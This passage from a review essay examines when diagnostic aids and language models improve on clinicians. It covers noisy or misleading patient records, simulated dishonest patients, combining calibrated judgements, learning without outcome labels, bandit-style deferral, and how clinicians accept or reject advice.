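With an error-free record, the best rule is to overrule clinicians who suspect disease in a patient with a negative test, because only 40% of those patients are ill. If the record contains errors, some suspected patients with a recorded negative really tested positive, and 90% of them are ill. When these patients make up a share $q$ of all suspected patients with a recorded negative, the proportion of that group who are ill is $0.4 + 0.5q$. This exceeds one half when $q$ is above 20%, and the aid then does better to follow the clinician in every case.

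An aid that has learned from records with the same error rate will make that change. An aid that has learned from clean records will not, and it gets $750 - 250q$ patients right however bad the record becomes:

| Entries reversed | Aid that learned from equally noisy records | Aid that learned from clean records | Clinician alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 750 | 750 | 700 |
| 10% | 725 | 725 | 700 |
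| 20% | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| 30% | 700 | 675 | 700 |
| 50% | 700 | 625 | 700 |

If the aid has learned how poor the context is, it never does worse than the clinician, but the hospital still loses the 50 extra correct diagnoses that a clean record would bring. If the aid has not learned this, it can do harm, because it keeps overruling clinicians based on entries that are no longer reliable.

The table also shows that the clinician's call matters more as the record gets worse. With a clean record, the call affects the diagnosis only for patients with a positive test, but beyond 20% errors it decides every case. The test result loses value more slowly on its own than as an addition to the clinician's call. At 20% errors, the recorded result alone would still be right for 620 patients, 70 more than calling everyone healthy, but it adds nothing to this clinician's call.

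An aid that relies too little on patient records is safer than one that relies on them too much. Suppose an aid learns from records with 30% errors and the hospital then fixes its record-keeping. The aid will keep following the clinician and get 700 diagnoses right instead of the 750 it could have, but the clinicians will do no worse than they did without it.

Missing entries do much less damage than false ones, provided the aid can detect that they are missing. If a random fraction $m$ of the test results is blank, the aid can follow the clinician, who is right 70% of the time, for those patients. It then gets $750 - 50m$ patients right, which is always at least as good as the clinician. The loss of $50m$ is a fifth of the loss from reversing the same proportion of entries. But if the software fills each blank with "negative", as a badly designed form might, the aid will miss most of the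 sick patients whose positive test went unrecorded. It then gets $750 - 200m$ right, which is worse than the clinician once more than a quarter of the entries are blank.

### Language models and misleading histories

General-purpose language models can now read a patient's notes and images together, so they are a natural test of these ideas. Unlike an aid trained by one hospital's clinicians, they have usually had no chance to learn how reliable that hospital's records are.

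Accurate context clearly helps the models. *A Comparative Assessment of ChatGPT, Gemini, and DeepSeek Accuracy* tested them on 138 picture cases from a well-known medical textbook series. With the image alone, the three models named the right diagnosis in 51%, 40% and 30% of cases. Adding a brief history raised these figures to 80%, 73% and 75%. The results probably overstate the models' ability, since the editors of teaching cases choose the details that matter, and the training data may have included some of the cases.

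In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, context raised accuracy from 10.6% to 24.0% over 1,260 answers, but it also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models* compared models with radiologists on real diagnostic tasks and found smaller, less certain gains. With the history and laboratory results, DeepSeek-R1 diagnosed 77 of 101 liver patients correctly, up from 69 without them, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

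These are all gains for the model working alone. A doctor who took the history already knows it, so an aid that scores 30 points higher after reading it may be no more useful to that doctor.

When the history is wrong, the same reliance on text becomes a problem. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, asked eight models whether chest X-rays were normal. They used 1,000 cases, half of them abnormal, and gave the models the X-ray together with text from the patient's report. They then replaced the text with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis, or replaced the X-ray and kept the text:

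| Model | X-ray and text agree | False text | False X-ray | Text alone | X-ray alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

A model that ignored the X-ray and followed the text completely would score 0.83 with true text and 0.17 with reversed text, and both models scored almost exactly that. Telling them to prioritize the image made little difference.

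The test is harsher on the models than it looks. The "right" answers came from radiologists' reports, as in CheXpert, which favored the text over the image. Restrepo's group also gave the models false text in every case, though such mix-ups are presumably rare in a real hospital. Following the text is sensible when it is usually right. On these figures, Gemini would do better with the text than with the X-ray alone unless about 23% of the texts were false. The models have the same fault as the aid in the four-group example, which keeps the same rule whatever the error rate. A careful radiologist who saw a normal X-ray and a report of fluid around the lungs would suspect a mix-up.

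Irrelevant material affected the newer models much less. The researchers added up to five made-up earlier reports on body parts such as the knee, wrist and brain, written to suggest the opposite of the current diagnosis. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini's from 0.86 to 0.85. Accuracy fell much further in some smaller models, from 0.79 to 0.66 for LLaVA 1.5 and from 0.85 to 0.71 for MedGemma 1.5, which is adapted to medicine.

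Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested more recent systems on real patients, mostly with bone and joint problems. They chose 32 cases with a feature they expected to mislead a careless reader, such as a second fracture that is easy to miss. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers of seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, against what had happened to each patient, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades. Of the 224 answers, 47 passed, and no system passed more than 8 of its 32.

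In one case, the team paired the X-ray with a history written to conflict with it. All seven systems chose the correct option from a list, but three failed because they had misread the X-ray, either in line with the false history or without analysing it independently. Another case had no image and described alarming symptoms along with their harmless explanation. Six of the seven systems still recommended tests for serious disease. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the systems follow a wrong history over a correct image. Their direct evidence is three answers to a single case, so the much larger experiment by Restrepo's group is a better guide to the strength of this tendency.

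*ClinEdge* did not test physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done better on its cases, which were chosen to be difficult. Its most useful finding for a hospital may be that the AI systems' errors overlapped. Their pass or fail results matched 74% of the time, compared with the 67% expected if their failures were independent. In 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong answer. A clinician who asks a second system to check the first may therefore mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

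### Patients who invent and patients who hold back

The record also depends on what patients tell the doctor. In *MedDialBench*, Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026) compared false information with missing information. One language model played the patient in 85 diagnostic cases, and five others played the doctor, asking questions and giving a diagnosis. In some conversations the patient withheld relevant facts, and in others the patient invented symptoms that pointed to a different illness. For example, a patient with harmless positional vertigo might claim slurred speech and blurred vision, which suggest a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain.

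| Model playing the doctor | Cooperative patient | Patient withholds facts | Patient invents symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6% | 76.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4% | 74.1% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 68.2% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.1% | 62.4% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.4% | 63.5% | 49.4% |

On average, accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when patients withheld facts and by about 22 when they invented symptoms. This difference is smaller than the fivefold gap in the four-group example, but in the same direction. Patients who invented symptoms still disclosed nearly as many true facts as cooperative ones did, so most of the harm came from the false information. Longer questioning helped the models recover withheld facts but did not protect them from invented symptoms.

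When simulated patients both withheld and invented information, average accuracy fell to 40%, below the roughly 49% expected if the two problems did independent damage. A patient who lies and hides the facts that would expose the lie leaves the doctor with little to check it against. Real patients probably lie less systematically than these simulated ones, and a human doctor can examine them, which the models could not.

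### Recognising a gap

In the four-group example, a blank entry did little harm because the aid detected it and deferred to the clinician. Language models do not do this reliably, and they lose accuracy when information is missing. *MedClarify* (2026) showed this loss by removing one type of evidence at a time, such as symptoms, examination findings or laboratory results.

Missing information doesn't always matter. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score for bleeding only adds points, so if the items a doctor already has come to 3, and the hospital admits everyone with a score above 1, the remaining items can't change the decision. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) uses clinical scoring systems to test whether models can tell when an incomplete score is enough. Recent models sometimes decided too early and sometimes declined to decide when the answer was already certain. They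 could explain the scoring rules correctly and did well when they had all the information, so their errors came from reasoning about what the missing items could be.

Models also differ in when they stop gathering information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) gave three models the same 200 sets of clinical evidence and let them give a diagnosis, ask for more information or pass the case to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 cases, the models did not all choose the same action. For one model, Qwen, the study also compared well-chosen extra information with information picked at random. The choice of information had a clearer effect on whether Qwen then gave a diagnosis than on whether the diagnosis was correct.

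The most serious failure is diagnosing from evidence that isn't there. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to diagnose chest X-rays, brain scans and skin photographs, but attached no images and gave only a description of the patient, such as age or sex. The models named diseases anyway, and the disease changed systematically with the description. In some answers, they wrote that the image was missing but still entered a disease in the separate diagnosis field. Hospital software that reads only that field would record the diagnosis without the warning. A learning aid later given that record as context would treat a guess from the patient's demographics as a reading of an image.

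## What the aid must observe in order to learn

In the four-group example, the best way to combine the test result with the clinician's call was easy to find because the table gave the number of ill patients in each group. A hospital has to count them from complete past records, which include the context, the clinician's call and the outcome for each patient. Such records are expensive to collect, so a rule that worked without them would be very useful. For instance, a hospital could average the clinician's probability of disease with the aid's, or follow whichever of the two is more confident.

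### Why calibrated probabilities are not enough

Peng and colleagues consider fixed rules that turn two probabilities of disease, one from the clinician and one from the aid, into a diagnosis. They call a rule *reliable* if it is never less accurate than the weaker party, whatever the patients are like, which is a lower bar than complementarity. They prove that even if both parties are perfectly calibrated, the only reliable rules always follow the same party, except when that party's probability is exactly 50% or the other party is completely certain.

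A small invented population shows how averaging can fail:

| Group | Patients | True state | Clinician | Aid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | healthy | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | 2 | ill | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| 3 | 12 | ill | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 4 | 3 | healthy | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 2 | ill | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| 6 | 12 | ill | 80% | 100% | 90% |

The clinician and the aid are both calibrated. Each gives a 40% chance of illness to five patients, of whom two are ill, and 80% to fifteen, of whom twelve are ill. Each alone makes 5 errors in 34 patients. The clinician, for example, misses the two patients in group 2 and raises a false alarm for the three in group 4. Averaging their estimates produces 6 errors, because the average is above 50% for everyone in groups 1 and 4. Following whichever is more confident produces the same 6 errors.

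The proof constructs a population like this for any rule that sometimes overrules the clinician and sometimes overrules the aid. It starts with a pair of probabilities for which the rule overrules the clinician, here 40% and 80%. It posits some patients who receive that pair and whom the rule gets wrong (group 1), then adds others until both the clinician and the aid are calibrated (groups 2 and 3). Among these 17 patients, the rule is less accurate than the clinician and no more accurate than the aid. The proof then repeats these steps for a pair on which the rule overrules the aid (groups 4 to 6). Over all six groups, the rule is less accurate than either the clinician or the aid.

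Calibration isn't enough to justify letting one party overrule the other, because it describes a party's probabilities over all patients, while overruling happens only when the two disagree. Suppose a calibrated aid gives 100 patients a 95% probability of disease, 5 of them are healthy, and the clinician judges only those 5 healthy, having noticed something reassuring about them. Letting the aid overrule the clinician at 95% would then turn five correct diagnoses into errors and correct none. Overruling is safe when a calibrated party gives a probability of 100%, because there are then no such exceptions, but few medical judgements are certain.

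The theorem uses populations built to make a particular rule fail, so it does not show that averaging usually fails. In a real clinic the average may well beat both parties, but a hospital can't tell from calibration alone whether its clinic is one where it does. The result also depends on measuring performance by the number of correct diagnoses. Under squared error, the average is never worse than the weaker party. In the example, the average has a total squared error of 2.76, against 3.60 for each party, even though it leads to more wrong diagnoses.

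Recording both parties' judgements together with the outcome for each patient solves the problem. The aid could then learn that every patient with one probability of 40% and one of 80% was healthy, and a rule using this fact would diagnose all 34 patients correctly.

Independent errors would also help. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 78% of the time. But a clinician and an aid often misjudge the same patients, particularly if the aid learned from clinicians. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that when the correlation between their errors exceeds a critical level, no way of combining them achieves complementarity. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that current models do not naturally meet its conditions for complementarity on real forecasting questions, and that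 prompts meant to make their errors opposite to people's had little effect. A hospital has to know patients' outcomes to measure this correlation.

### Why complete records are scarce

In the four-group example, the case for overruling clinicians depends on the estimate that only 40% of the patients whom they suspect despite a negative test are ill. To estimate that share to within ten percentage points, a hospital needs about 90 such patients, or about 360 patients in all. With ten yes-or-no items in the record instead of one, there would be 2,048 groups, so the aid would need many more patients and would have to assume that similar patients have similar risks.

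A bigger obstacle is that clinicians' decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees, a problem known as *selective labels*. Suppose clinicians biopsy only the patients they suspect have the disease. Among patients with a positive test, 90% of biopsies find the disease, although only 65% of all such patients have it. Among patients with a negative test, the figures are 40% and 25%. An aid that learned from the biopsies and the test results would overestimate the risk for patients in general.

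Such an aid could still learn to overrule false alarms, because those patients have biopsies, but not to overrule a clinician's decision to clear a patient, because nobody checks the patients whom clinicians clear. If a missed case counts as much as three false alarms, the best rule overrules some of these decisions, but the hospital's data would contain no evidence of this.

Treatment can hide outcomes too. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, no one learns whether the patient would have recovered. Testing a model only on patients with known outcomes can then misrepresent its accuracy. The study therefore fills in the missing outcomes with experts' opinions about what would have happened.

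Differences between doctors can partly make up for the missing results of patients who had no biopsy. If one doctor orders biopsies for 80% of patients and another for 40% of very similar patients, the first doctor's results give an idea of what the second misses. This works only where doctors differ, so it can't help with the kinds of patients that all doctors agree need no biopsy.

Outcomes can also come late. Einhorn's pathologists rated biopsies straight away, but no one could check the ratings until the patients' survival times were known. By then a hospital may have new tests, treatments and staff.

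Because outcomes are so hard to get, developers often use clinicians' opinions as the truth. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, a paper on medical AI's neglect of treatment outcomes, show how little this can reveal. Their example is HealthBench, a test of language models' answers to health questions, in which the model GPT-4.1 acts as grader. Its developers reported that it agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other. On 5,105 answers, GPT-4.1 and two clinicians each judged whether the answer was free of factual errors:

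| GPT-4.1's judgement | Both clinicians yes | Clinicians split | Both clinicians no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| No | 221 | 208 | 205 |

All three graders agreed on 3,380 answers. If they were right about those and GPT-4.1 was wrong about all the others, GPT-4.1 was 66.2% accurate and the clinicians about 88%. If GPT-4.1 was instead right every time, the clinicians were 78.5% accurate. Both cases are extreme, but the table is equally consistent with either, so a high rate of agreement cannot show whether a grader is better or worse than the clinicians.

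What clinicians tell researchers may also differ from what they do. In a later version of the test for medical professionals, Kaul and Khurshid traced about 86% of the clinicians' criteria on clinical facts and decisions to a guideline or similar document. In practice, clinicians follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. Some of the departures are presumably errors, but others may reflect good judgement about particular patients. An aid that learned from clinicians' stated opinions would mostly learn the guidelines, which it could be trained on directly.

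### Aids that learned from choices alone

Some designers trained their aids on clinicians' choices instead of patient outcomes. OrderRex, a program from Stanford, learned from hospital records which tests and drugs clinicians tend to order for similar patients, much as an online shop suggests products. In *OrderRex clinical user testing* (Kumar, Aikens and colleagues, 2020), 43 physicians entered orders for five simulated patients. The program was available for a random selection of the cases, and the physicians used its suggestions in nearly all of them. A panel of clinicians judged the orders about as appropriate with the program as without it, and the physicians placed slightly more orders when they had it. The program was convenient, but the trial found no augmentation, at least as far as clinicians' opinions can measure it.

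Learning only from the best clinicians may not improve an aid's suggestions. *An evaluation of clinical order patterns machine-learned from clinician cohorts stratified by patient mortality outcomes* (2018) compared suggestions learned from clinicians whose patients died less often than expected with suggestions learned from all clinicians. Across six common diagnoses, those learned from the low-mortality group matched clinical guidelines less well (AUROC 0.79 to 0.84) than those learned from all clinicians (0.86 to 0.91). The comparison favoured the larger group, which supplied five times as many patients. Death rates are also a noisy measure of skill because they depend so much on who the patients are. Both sets of suggestions matched the guidelines better than the hospital's standard order lists.

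These results come from an earlier generation of software. The current models most like OrderRex are trained on electronic health records, represented as long sequences of medical events. Kaul and Khurshid reviewed general-purpose medical models developed since 2023, and to their knowledge only this type learns from both treatments and what happened to the patients afterwards. The large language models learn mainly from text, such as publications and guidelines.

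*The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) measures how much worse an aid performs when it learns from clinicians' records instead of outcomes. Researchers trained some models to predict whether a person had a recorded diagnosis of diabetes, poor kidney function or anaemia, and others to predict the result of a laboratory test for the condition. They used each model to choose the 10% of people most worth testing. The models trained on recorded diagnoses found 26%, 23% and 29% fewer cases, respectively, than those trained on test results. For anaemia, they needed 15 tests to find one case, compared with 11 for the models trained on test results and 33 for testing at random. The models therefore learned a lot from clinicians' records, but a hospital able to measure the outcome would find noticeably more disease. Adding people with positive laboratory tests to those with recorded diagnoses recovered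 part of the difference.

### Using experts' agreement where outcomes are missing

When doctors never order a biopsy for a certain kind of patient, their agreement is itself a clue that such patients are healthy. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, turn this into a method:

1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions from the record.
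2. Pick out the cases where it predicts a decision with at least 95% probability.
3. Discard those where the prediction depends on only one or a few experts. To find them, estimate how much it would change if each expert's past cases counted for slightly more.
4. In the remaining cases, treat the experts' decision as the right answer. Everywhere else, use the recorded outcome.
5. Train the aid on this mixture.

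The method needs only one expert's decision for each past case, which is all that most hospitals have. It improves the aid if the experts are right more often than the recorded outcomes are in the cases from step 4.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested it on emergency patients' vital signs, with 20 simulated experts deciding who needed priority. The recorded outcome was whether the patient went into hospital. This was an imperfect guide, because the researchers defined older patients and those in severe pain as also needing priority. The simulated experts recognised those patients reliably but judged some others badly. In further tests, they were biased against women. The table gives the AUROC for identifying patients who really needed priority:

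| Simulated experts | Outcomes only | Experts' decisions only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at random about younger patients without pain | 0.796 | 0.544 | 0.858 |
| Usually wrong about those patients | 0.796 | 0.432 | 0.860 |
| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| One sees 95% of the women and turns them all away | 0.795 | 0.615 | 0.801 |
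| All turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

In the first two rows, the experts' decisions alone are very poor training data, but the method keeps the part on which the experts agree and gains about six points. In the next three rows it gains one or two points, because the bias is not strong or widespread enough to look like agreement. In the last row the aid learns the experts' shared prejudice, as a model of many clinicians would. De-Arteaga's group suggest checking whether the method greatly changes the proportions of women and men whom the aid selects. That change was far larger in the last row than in the other three biased cases, but a smaller change also appeared when the method was working properly.

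The simulations favour the method because, except in the tests of bias, the researchers assumed that the experts were right wherever they agreed. The method also doesn't pass on any of the clinicians' intuition. If a decision depends on something outside the record, the model in step 1 can't predict it with 95% probability, so the case never reaches step 4.

### Accepting, intervening or asking

Another remedy is to obtain outcomes only where they are most useful. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023), in *Online Decision Mediation*, describe an aid that stands between a junior clinician and a senior doctor, whose diagnosis they treat as correct. For each patient, the aid sees the record and the junior's diagnosis. It can accept the diagnosis, intervene with its own, or ask the senior doctor, who then decides. Intervening carries a small penalty and asking a larger one, but the aid learns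 the right answer only when it asks.

Suppose a wrong diagnosis carries a loss of 1, intervening 0.1 and asking 0.3. The junior diagnoses mild impairment in a patient with memory problems. The aid gives mild impairment a probability of 30% and dementia 60%. Accepting the diagnosis has an expected loss of 0.7 and intervening 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Both are higher than 0.3, so the aid asks. If it had given dementia a probability of 85%, intervening would have had an expected loss of 0.25 and been the best choice.

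This rule would be ideal if the aid's probabilities were right, but a new aid may be confidently wrong. It then doesn't ask, so it gets no correction and makes the same mistake with the next patient. The usual remedy in bandit problems is to try different options now and then. That fails here because the aid learns nothing from accepting or intervening, whatever happens to the patient.

Jarrett and colleagues instead reduce the penalty for asking the senior when the answer would teach the aid a lot. To estimate how much it would learn, the aid compares many versions of its model, all consistent with the data so far. If some versions confidently diagnose dementia and others confidently reject it, the senior's answer will rule some of them out. If every version gives a 50% chance of dementia, the case is hard, but the answer would teach the aid little. The aid asks often early on, and the penalty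 returns to normal as the versions converge.

The experiments covered six tasks, two of them medical, which were diagnosing early Alzheimer's disease and grading lung disease in people with cystic fibrosis. In each run the aid started almost from nothing and saw 2,000 patients. It had lower total costs than every alternative tested. In the Alzheimer's task it accepted 90 wrong diagnoses, compared with 128 for a version that asked equally often but without regard to what it would learn. The figures for cystic fibrosis were 80 and 93.

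These tests simulated the junior clinicians by altering the correct diagnosis at random half the time, so the juniors knew nothing that was not in the record. The method would waste such knowledge anyway, because its model predicts the correct diagnosis from the record alone. The aid accepts or replaces the junior's diagnosis but does not use it to update its probabilities. Adding that diagnosis to the model's inputs would bring the design closer to the one in the dominance argument, with the senior's answers supplying the outcomes.

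A senior doctor can be wrong too. In *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback*, Seraj, Meng and Sylvain (2025) let a program consult a person of limited accuracy whenever its own choice is too uncertain. In one version, the program always follows the advice. Their upper bound on the program's losses includes a term for these consultations, which is zero if the person is always right and grows as the person becomes less accurate. They measure uncertainty by how evenly the program's preferences are spread across its options, so the program may keep asking about cases that are simply hard, which the design by Jarrett's team tries to avoid.

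### The clinician as one adviser among several

Bandit methods can also treat the clinician as one of several advisers and learn from results whom to follow. The learner's *regret* is the difference between the total score of the best adviser and its own. Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues (2011), in *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees*, give a method called Exp4.P that keeps regret small. For each patient:

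1. Every adviser recommends one of the available options.
2. The program picks an option at random, favouring those backed by advisers with a high weight. Every option keeps a small minimum chance.
3. It observes the result of the chosen option only, as a score between 0 and 1.
4. It divides this score by the chance that it had of choosing the option, which makes up for rarely trying some of them.
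5. It raises the weights of the advisers who recommended options that did well.

With $N$ advisers, $K$ options and $T$ patients, the program's total score $G$ satisfies

$$G \ge G_{\max} - 6\sqrt{K\,T\,\ln(N/\delta)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $G_{\max}$ is the best adviser's total. One of the advisers must choose at random, and $\ln(N/\delta)$ must be no larger than $KT$. If the clinician is an adviser, the program can't fall further than this below the clinician. It is sure to do better only if some other adviser is enough better than the clinician to outweigh the regret.

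The 16 rules from the four-group example can serve as advisers. The best of them is right for 75% of patients, against 70% for the clinician. Adding the random adviser gives $N = 17$, and with two options and $\delta = 0.05$, the regret is at most $20.5\sqrt{T}$. After 10,000 patients, this is an average of up to 20 percentage points per patient, four times the best rule's 5-point lead over the clinician. The bound guarantees, at the same confidence level, that the program has overtaken the clinician only after about 168,000 patients.

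That number is very pessimistic, since the bound holds even if patients change in whatever way makes learning hardest. If the patient population stayed the same, a simple count would find the best rule after hundreds or thousands of cases. The bound is more encouraging about missing outcomes. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a learner that sees only the chosen option's result needs about $K$ times as many cases as one that sees the results of all $K$ options, or about twice as many when there are two options. The random choice in step 2 makes this possible. Selective labels do so much damage because clinicians do not choose whom to test at random. A hospital could learn when to overrule a clinician's reassurance by giving biopsies to a small random sample of the patients its clinicians had cleared, though this might be hard to justify for an invasive test.

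When the advisers are just the clinician and a model, a method that looks for the best adviser can at most match the better of the two. Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making*, avoid this ceiling by learning how to weight the advisers' opinions together. If $N$ advisers are equally good, each with an average squared error of $a$, and the average product of any two advisers' errors is $c$, the best weighted combination has an error of

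$$\frac{a-c}{N} + c.$$

Suppose a clinician and an aid each have an error of 1. Their combination has an error of 0.75 if $c$ is 0.5, but 0.95 if $c$ is 0.9. The higher value of $c$ is more likely if the aid learned from clinicians like this one.

In simulations with 4 to 128 advisers, the best version of the method by Abels and colleagues did better overall than methods that look for a single adviser. It could benefit from an adviser who was usually wrong by giving that adviser's opinions a negative weight. But when the options' scores were spread out and every adviser was better than chance, a simple average with no learning was nearly optimal.

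## When the clinician sees the advice and decides

In the dominance argument, the rule's diagnosis becomes the final decision. In most hospitals, the clinician still decides after seeing the aid's suggestion. Even the best possible rule can therefore improve diagnosis only if clinicians follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

### Eight ways a case can end

For each patient, the clinician's first judgement, the aid's advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Campagner and colleagues call these *reliance patterns* and write each as three digits in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In pattern 101, for example, the clinician was right, the aid was wrong, and the clinician kept the right answer. These are the counts for two of their seven datasets:

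| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both right, final decision right | 947 | 6,464 |
| 110 | Both right, final decision wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 101 | Clinician right, rejects wrong advice | 202 | 954 |
| 100 | Clinician right, accepts wrong advice | 21 | 540 |
| 011 | Clinician wrong, accepts right advice | 46 | 827 |
| 010 | Clinician wrong, rejects right advice | 238 | 251 |
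| 001 | Both wrong, final decision right | 1 | 245 |
| 000 | Both wrong, final decision wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| | All readings | 1,548 | 10,580 |

Suppose that the final decision never departs from a judgement that the clinician and the aid share, so that 110 and 001 never occur. The final decision can then differ from the aid's advice only when the clinician overrules the aid. Each 101 puts the final decisions one ahead of the aid, and each 010 puts them one behind. In the same way, each 011 puts them one ahead of the unaided clinician, and each 100 one behind. Campagner's team therefore prove that complementarity holds exactly when

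$$\Pr(101) > \Pr(010) \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(011) > \Pr(100).$$

In words, clinicians must be right more often than not when they overrule the aid, and the aid must be right more often than not when they give way to it. Settling most disagreements correctly is not enough. In the study of bleeding seen on endoscopy, clinicians settled 786 of 1,510 disagreements (52%) correctly, but the aid alone was more accurate because clinicians who overruled it were right 410 times and wrong 649 times.

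Clinicians sometimes abandon a judgement that the aid shares. The general theorem allows for this by adding the difference between the 001 and 110 cases to both comparisons. With that correction, the counts in the table reproduce the results of both studies.

Complementarity failed in the knee study. The radiologists made 1,196 correct readings with the aid, against 1,242 for the aid alone. They overruled the aid 440 times and were right in only 202 of those cases, which put them 36 correct readings behind it. They lost another 10 by changing answers on which they and the aid had agreed. When they switched to the aid's answer, it was right 46 times out of 67, so they still finished 15 ahead of their unaided score of 1,181.

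In the colorectal study, the endoscopists overruled the aid 1,205 times and were right in 954 (79%). They deferred to it 1,367 times, and the aid was right in 827 (60%). When they changed their minds in cases where they and the aid had agreed, they added a net 72 correct diagnoses. With the aid, the endoscopists made 8,490 correct diagnoses in total, compared with 8,131 for the endoscopists alone and 7,715 for the aid alone.

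Endoscopists found the right answer 245 times when both they and the aid had been wrong. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same experiment in *Beyond AI advice* and give details that help explain this. The endoscopists diagnosed each lesion once without advice and again with it, at least two weeks later, and they could answer "uncertain", which counted as wrong. Some of them probably answered "uncertain" the first time and made up their minds the second. Some of the apparent responses to advice may also be the ordinary inconsistency of people who judge the same case twice.

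Counts from Campagner and colleagues suggest that clinicians in the four failures rejected the aid's advice too often. Radiologists in the knee study kept their own answer in 87% of disagreements, and clinicians in the other three kept theirs in 68% to 74%. In all four, clinicians would have scored higher by always accepting the advice. Campagner and colleagues instead describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong aid discourages clinicians from correcting its mistakes.

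Clinicians who usually keep their own answer can still succeed when they are more accurate than the aid. Endoscopists assessing ulcerative colitis kept their answer in 73% of disagreements, about as often as the clinicians in the failures, but they achieved complementarity. Their initial answers were right in 55% of those disagreements, compared with 44% for the knee radiologists. The theorem only tallies the results of disagreements, so it cannot explain why clinicians settle them as they do. To explain that, we need to know how well they can tell good advice from bad.

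### Telling good advice from bad

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, work out what happens to a user who can't tell the difference. Their aid is right 70% of the time, and the user alone 60%. The user considers each suggestion and accepts half of them, regardless of whether they are right. After a rejection there is less time left to solve the problem, so the user is right only 40% of the time. The result is

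$$0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.55,$$

which is worse than either of them alone. The loss of time is what brings the result below 60%. A user who was still right 60% of the time after a rejection would score 65%. That is augmentation, but it is less than the user would get by accepting everything.

Now suppose that the user accepts 70% of correct suggestions and only 30% of wrong ones, and loses no accuracy after a rejection. If the user's errors and the aid's are unrelated, the user's accuracy rises to

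$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.742,$$

which is complementarity. The terms are the correct suggestions accepted, the correct ones rejected by a user who finds the answer anyway, and the wrong ones rejected by a user who knows better.

The result changes if the aid can solve every problem the user can. The user still rejects 70% of wrong suggestions but never has a right answer to replace them. Accuracy falls to 67%, below the aid's own 70%. Lehner and colleagues thought such dependence between user and aid usually had a small effect, but concluded that building aids to mimic human experts may be misguided. This is a problem for a learning aid, which may reproduce much of what its users already know.

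Real users are worse than the user in this example at telling good advice from bad. Berger and Analytis's team examined ten datasets, four of them medical, and estimated how people responded when they disagreed with an aid. People switched to the aid's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and 20% of the time when it was wrong and their own answer was right. In both cases, they mostly kept their own answers.

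These two rates go a long way towards explaining when advice leads to complementarity. Take a clinician who is right 75% of the time and an aid that is right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. Both are right in 60% of cases, only the clinician in 15% and only the aid in 20%. At the rates above, the final accuracy is

$$0.60 + 0.15 \times 0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.34 = 0.788,$$

better than the clinician and worse than the aid. If we swap the two accuracies, so that the clinician is right 80% of the time and the aid 75%, the result is 0.811, which is better than both. The clinician's ability to judge advice is the same in both calculations. Keeping one's own answer is simply a better policy for the more accurate party.

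People also seem to adjust too little as aids improve. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 participants performed a signal detection task with and without a diagnostic aid, while the researchers varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. Participants using the aid always performed worse than an ideal user would. They fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the conditions in which people most need to rely on the aid.

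### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also mistake an aid's agreement for independent support, as the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment did. This error is called *correlation neglect*, and Amin and colleagues worked out its consequences in the model of shared and separate cues described earlier.

In their model, the clinician knows how accurate the aid is but treats all its cues as new. Let $n_0$ be the number of cues that general knowledge of the disease is worth, $n_H$ the clinician's cues, $n_A$ the aid's cues, and $\lambda$ the information overlap. The aided clinician's expected squared error is then

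$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{2\lambda n_A}{T^2}, \qquad T = n_0 + n_H + n_A.$$

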